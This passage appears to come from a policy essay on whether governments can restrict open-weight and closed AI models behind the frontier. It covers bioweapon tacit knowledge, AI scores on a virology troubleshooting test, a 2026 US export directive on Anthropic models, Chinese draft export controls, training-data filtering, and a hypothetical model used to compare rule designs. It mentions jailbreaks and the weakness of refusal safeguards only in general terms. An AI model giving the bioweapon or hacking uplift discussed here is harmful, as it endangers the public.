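Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, thinks that debates like these exaggerate what published information can do. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) examines state programmes, including the American, Soviet and Iraqi ones, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She argues that much of the skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and from experienced colleagues and can't fully write it down. When the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant, written instructions weren't enough. Managers had to send experienced staff, and the plant still took years to succeed.

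Organisation matters as much in her account. Scientists solve problems by talking to one another, and a secret programme keeps them apart. Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and years without police interference. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo and killed nobody, partly because the strain was harmless. Its deadliest attack, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, used a chemical weapon.

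The horsepox project is evidence both for and against the idea that tacit knowledge limits who can make a virus. A World Health Organization committee that heard about the project concluded that it had not taken exceptional skill, money or time. But Evans had studied this family of viruses for decades, and what looks unexceptional to such a committee may be beyond almost everyone else. The better objection is that people can now buy some of the skill. Evans's team bought its DNA pieces from a company whose expert staff made them. That work still takes tacit knowledge, but the customer no longer needs to have it.

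AI might supply another part. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025), by Götting and colleagues, consists of practical questions about experiments that had gone wrong. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. A novice would otherwise get this kind of troubleshooting knowledge from a colleague. Mehta and Hopkins add that automated laboratories could do some of the manual work.

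In the 2025 laboratory trial, however, chatbots gave beginners no clear advantage. The tacit barrier was probably much lower for people with a biology degree and some laboratory experience, who needed help only with particular steps. An attacker also still has to keep a group working together in secret. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has strong evidence on this problem, but whether AI helps with it is untested. The need for tacit knowledge is therefore a good reason to doubt that published papers alone produce weapons, but it is a poor safeguard to rely on for another ten years.

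### What carries over to AI

Nobody can recall a paper or a model's weights after publication. The H5N1 case showed that review by the journal comes too late, so in biology the review moved earlier, to the funder. The equivalent for AI is to test a model before anyone publishes its weights, and to decide in advance which results would stop the release.

Physical checkpoints have remained useful longer than secrecy has. The poliovirus sequence had been public for 45 years when the government issued its latest screening rules, and checking DNA orders was still worthwhile. Such a check works the same way whether a customer got advice from the newest closed model, an old open one or a textbook. In biology, then, a government can guard against the misuse of trailing-edge models without restricting the models, provided it closes the gaps in screening.

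Compute thresholds, like lists of controlled biological agents, are easy to check but miss whatever reaches the same danger by another route, as horsepox did. Tests of a model's abilities are the counterpart of a functional definition in biology. Someone still has to decide which score is too high, but these tests may be easier to apply than the biological version, because an evaluator can run the same tasks on every model, while a committee has to guess how an experiment will turn out.

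The biggest difference between AI and biology is that an open-weight model can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, while a paper about a virus can't do the laboratory work. Hacking also has no equivalent of the DNA supplier, which every attacker needs and which can screen orders before filling them. The lesson from biology about checkpoints therefore applies much less to hacking than to AI-assisted biology.

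Governments also have less leverage over AI developers than over biologists. Washington pays for most American research on human pathogens. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* puts the share without federal funding at about 25%. Washington could therefore impose both of its 2026 policies as grant conditions, without waiting for Congress. Private investors pay for frontier AI, and no American grant condition would have affected Z.ai. AI also has far more users. Fewer than 300 organisations register to hold select agents, while more than a billion people use AI, most of them for things no government wants to stop.

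The H5N1 researchers could not share their methods without enabling recipients to use them independently, but Anthropic could let defenders use Mythos Preview without giving them a copy. That advantage lasted only until GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building exploits.

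## Which restrictions behind the frontier can be enforced, and what they cost

A government that wants to restrict models behind the frontier has about six tools. They differ mainly in how many people have to obey them. The table gives rough estimates of that number for each tool.

| Tool | Who must comply | Roughly how many | How a breach would show | Effect once copies exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
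| Limits on publishing weights | Developers of strong open-weight models | One or two dozen, in several countries | At once, because publishing is public | None on that model |
| Export licences for models | Companies that sell closed models or send weights abroad | Five to ten American firms at the frontier | Poorly, since a foreigner can borrow an American's account | None |
| Duties on download sites and hosts | Sites that distribute models and companies that run them for customers | One dominant site, a few others, perhaps a hundred hosts | Quickly for exact copies, slowly for altered or renamed ones | Some, because copies become harder to find and run |
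| Customer checks for rented computing | Cloud companies | A few giants and perhaps several hundred small firms | Slowly, when an investigation turns up a false identity | Some, for models too big for a home computer |
| Removing dangerous training data | Developers | One or two dozen, and more as training gets cheaper | Only when someone tests the model | None on old models, but lasting in every copy of a new one |
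| Bans on particular uses | Everyone | More than a billion people use AI | When a victim complains or police find evidence | The ban applies to every copy |

Restrictions that apply to only a few companies are the easiest to enforce, but most of them stop working for a given model once someone has a copy of it. The restrictions that still work after that apply to hundreds of companies or the whole public.

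### The directive of 12 June 2026

The United States has used export controls once to restrict access to a model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Its older models kept running. According to an essay in Lawfare, officials were worried about a possible "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards against hacking.

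The government backed down in two steps. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The letter came 18 days after the order (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). When its safeguards block a request, Anthropic now sends it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The company said researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, had found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong", according to the Free Press Journal.

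The legal basis was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department told one company in a private letter that it needed a licence. Officials cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. American rules also treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export only if someone "releases" it, and Fable 5 customers get answers to their questions without ever seeing the weights.

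The government could argue that distillation lets customers extract a model's abilities from its answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the finished product, but giving a foreigner in the United States the finished product doesn't count as an export. A company sued over the directive on 23 June, but the government withdrew it a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

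The order took effect within hours because one company controlled access to both models. The day after the order, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use it, and advertised it as a model without borders. Z.ai must have prepared the release beforehand, so the order didn't cause it, but the shutdown gave the company a good sales pitch.

### Where export controls still work

American export rules exempt software that its maker has published. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights, so a company could have avoided the licence requirement by posting its weights online. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung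 and Wang, 2026) concludes that Washington has no legal tool for controlling weights, and reports that Chinese legal scholars are aware of this gap.

Congress could remove the exemption, but requiring a licence wouldn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Khawam argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". One is access to closed models, since a developer can cut off a customer. Others are weights that haven't been published yet, and the chips and hosting that large models need. Most models behind the frontier already have published weights, so the first two chokepoints no longer apply to them.

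### Download sites and rented computers

A duty on Hugging Face, the leading website for open models, would be hard to carry out because the site hosts so many files. Cheung and Wang report that users have made more than 100,000 altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on that site alone. Reviewing each one for an hour would take one person about 56 working years. Software can recognise exact copies quickly, but it has more trouble with a model that someone has retrained or merged with another.

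Sites that host models already struggle to keep out files that might harm the people who download them. By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had found 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, according to War on the Rocks. A ban on a model would be harder to enforce. Most users would want the site to remove harmful files, but people who want a banned model will look for it elsewhere, for example on file-sharing networks.

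According to an essay in Lawfare, the Trump administration reportedly considered putting Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, on the Entity List and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. A rule based on nationality would be easy to apply to original models, but it would not cover an American open-weight model with the same hacking capabilities.

Duties on hosts and cloud companies have more effect because the strongest open-weight models are so large. GLM-5.3 needs about ten H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, an attacker would pay $20 an hour, or about $3,400 a week. That is affordable, but renting the chips usually requires an account and a payment, and a cloud company can ask who is paying. The Biden administration proposed reporting rules for cloud companies, but they never took effect, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind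 them.

Identity checks on cloud customers would give police a name to start with, though it might be false. They wouldn't tell the cloud company what the customer was doing. An attacker could also rent from a country without such rules or use a small model at home, which would be enough for most of the fraud and disinformation campaigns that Puri studied. Identification is therefore most useful for the few uses of open-weight models that need a lot of computing, and a threshold like the one Kembery suggested would exempt everyone else.

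### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also remove dangerous material from training text so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion weights after filtering out text related to biological weapons. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text related to biological weapons, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Ordinary safeguards, which teach a model to refuse, are much easier to remove.

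A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information it is given, for example through a search engine, so an attacker with the right papers can recover some of the help that filtering removed. Filtering also works much better for biology than for hacking, because a model that writes good software already has most of the knowledge needed to find flaws in it. Z.ai also built some of GLM-5.3's hacking ability after the initial training, by letting the model practise.

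A regulator would have to test for compliance by retraining the model on a set budget and seeing what it learned. It could feasibly do this for one or two dozen developers, but only if they submit their models before publishing them.

### Matching rules to the people in control

Laws on deepfakes, computer intrusion and fraud apply to any copy of any model, but mostly after the harm is done. In his blog essay *Responsibility follows control*, the open-source developer Dries Buytaert argues that each rule should fall on whoever controls the decision it governs. He would let governments block a release only when safeguards in products and rules on use couldn't prevent a serious danger in time. The risk of a pandemic probably fits that test better than the risk of fraud.

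An essay in Tech Policy Press opposes banning open models but supports requiring their developers to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. Such a duty would have covered Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 without a published safety framework, if American law had applied to Z.ai.

### China's choice

The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so China's policy on them matters more than America's. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that the Chinese government could certainly stop their release but hasn't decided how to balance openness against security.

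Openness has suited China so far. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that the country had only 5% of America's computing power. Publishing weights lets developers elsewhere improve the models for free, and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to them. It also wins foreign users, since Americans "just don't accept" a Chinese company's hosted service, as a Zhipu manager put it. A senior Zhipu engineer, whom Cheung and Wang also interviewed, thought publication changed little for China's security, because most people lack the computing power to run such models at scale and the United States has better ones. That reasoning considers only threats to China, not threats to others, such as South Korean banks.

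Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end the releases, because the government already controls the Chinese internet closely. He thinks hacking against Chinese targets might end them. According to CNAS (2026), Reuters reported in July that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with options as strict as barring public release.

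Chinese scholars have proposed both kinds of target. Chen Bing of Nankai University suggests three tiers: developers would only have to register basic models, officials would assess the security of frontier models before export, and developers would mostly keep the most sensitive technology closed. Huang Li wants a list of abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, that would bar a model from open release at any time.

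On 16 October China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would prohibit exports of technology that generates malicious code and restrict exports of technology that discovers software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would also prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. Another target is "top-ranked" models, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), so the models covered would change as rankings change.

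The proposed controls have large exceptions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or app, or technology that is already public. Even the Chinese government therefore could not use these controls to restrict GLM-5.3, which is already public. Exporters of open-source technology would get simplified licences, but whether the next Z.ai model gets a licence would depend on how officials read the rules on hacking. Public consultation closed on 15 November.

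Analysts disagree about whether China will keep releasing its models openly. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, thinks the country's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft only as a sign of a potential shift. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the release of open models but isn't doing so.

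### What restriction costs

Countries without their own frontier developers would lose the most if the United States and China both stopped publishing weights. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* draws on an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 other jurisdictions. Fifty of the projects build language models, and 40 of those disclose how. Of these 40, 17 start from scratch, 19 build on an existing open-weight model, and four do both, so 23 depend at least partly on weights that someone else published. Singapore's national programme, for example, built a model on Qwen.

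These projects would keep the copies they have, but once those became outdated, a country would have to rent newer models from a foreign company whose government could cut off access. Before June 2026 that risk seemed theoretical. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the directive showed the world that Washington had a "kill switch". At a June panel reported in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), the former American official Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would now lean towards Chinese open-weight models. The restriction on American closed models may have increased demand for open-weight models, which nobody can restrict.

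Restricting open models would also hurt competition. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones and cede leadership in open models to other countries. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July letter opposing broad restrictions. It points out that open-source software supports most of the internet and many American military systems.

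The comparison with open-source software is only partly right, because users of a program want the repaired version, while attackers prefer the unsafe version of a model. The signatories also have commercial interests, including Nvidia, which sells chips to anyone who runs an open model. Anthropic has one too, since it sells closed models, and it has named safety as its main worry about open weights. But Anthropic also gives a reason not to rely on release limits, since the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army.

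Researchers need weights for work that a hosted model doesn't allow. The test of filtered training data required retraining the models. Anyone halfway through an experiment on Fable 5 on 12 June had to stop for more than two weeks. With the weights, a hospital can also protect patients' privacy by running a model on its own computers and never sending their records to another company.

Export controls on weights would also affect ordinary users' privacy. Any download might be an export, so a site would have to check who each downloader was. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* raises this objection and adds that such controls would do little about domestic misuse. After the June directive, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed controls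 based on users' nationality, which would mean something like a passport check before someone could use a chatbot.

Defenders also use open models. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, which tested GLM-5.2, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Glasswing's backlog of unrepaired flaws supports his view. A defender may still have good reason to want a model that never refuses, since a request to examine an attack can look just like a request to carry one out.

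### Harm that nobody pays for

People who favour restriction reply that these costs are easy to see because companies and governments bear them and complain, while the harm from a published model falls mostly on strangers. Z.ai gains customers and reputation from GLM-5.3, but the people whose records a hacker steals with it had no say in its release. Economists call this an externality, as when a factory doesn't pay for the damage its smoke does.

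Some invented figures illustrate the reply. Suppose a million people use an open model, and each gains $300 a year compared with using the next best one, for a total of $300 million. Suppose the model also adds 100 deaths a year, the marginal risk of the common model in the earlier example, and that society values preventing each death at $10 million. The harm is then $1 billion, so the release does more harm than good even though every user benefits. If the model adds only ten deaths, the harm is $100 million and the release is worth having. Nobody can yet measure the number of added deaths to within a factor of ten.

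Governments often deal with externalities by making whoever causes the harm pay for it, which is difficult here because victims of hacking rarely learn which model the attacker used, and the developer may be in another country. This makes rules that apply before the harm more attractive, if the harm is large enough. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes a difficult balance for export officials, since controlling too little and controlling too much both have serious downsides.

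### Four designs and one model

A hypothetical model, Heron, shows how four kinds of rule behave over time. When released, Heron is the best hacking model, with a score of 60. The best score rises by 20 points a year, and officials consider any model above 50 dangerous. The cost of matching Heron starts at $100 million and falls by two-thirds a year. After six months, about the lag testers have measured, a foreign developer publishes the weights of an equally good model.

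The four rules are:

- **Fixed threshold:** a developer must keep the weights of any model above 50 private, for good.
- **Moving threshold:** a developer must keep weights private only while its model is within 15 points of the best.
- **Delay:** a developer of a model above 50 may publish its weights 12 months after release and must share access with defenders in the meantime.
- **Use and materials:** a developer may publish at once, but cloud companies check large customers, DNA suppliers screen orders, and police pursue criminals.

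| Design | Heron at release | Heron after one year | Heron after three years | Who must comply after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Private | Private, though its foreign equal is public | Private, though a match costs $3.7 million to train | Every developer that can afford a match |
| Moving threshold | Private | Free to publish since month nine | Free to publish | The few developers near the frontier |
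| Delay | Private, with access for defenders | Published | Public | Developers of models above 50 released in the past year |
| Use and materials | Published | Public | Public | Cloud companies, DNA suppliers and every user |

The fixed threshold gains six months before the foreign release. After that, it places a heavy burden on Heron's developer and users while adding little safety. But it is the only one of the first three that keeps Heron classified as dangerous for as long as it is.

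Under the moving threshold, Heron becomes free to publish because its rivals have improved. If the best score rose by 40 points a year instead of 20, Heron would no longer be covered after four and a half months. Faster progress would therefore shorten the protection when defenders had the most to do.

The delay lasts 12 months however fast rivals move, so hospitals and software makers know when to expect the weights. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the date before anyone knows how long the defences will take. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers, with openness depending on demonstrated safety. Under that approach, Heron's release would depend on meeting a safety condition instead of reaching a date, which could amount to a permanent ban if nobody can meet the condition.

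Rules on use and materials give defenders no head start, because criminals could still download the world's best hacking model on the day of its release. Three years later, these are the only rules that can still limit the harm from the copies of Heron in circulation. They would work best if the danger were a virus, because an attacker would still have to get an order past DNA screening.

The foreign release limits the head start under each of the first three designs to six months. If Beijing made its developers wait another year, until month 18, models like Heron would stay off the internet for 18 months under the fixed threshold, 12 under the delay and nine under the moving threshold. In September the United States and China set up a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, where officials could discuss such a wait.
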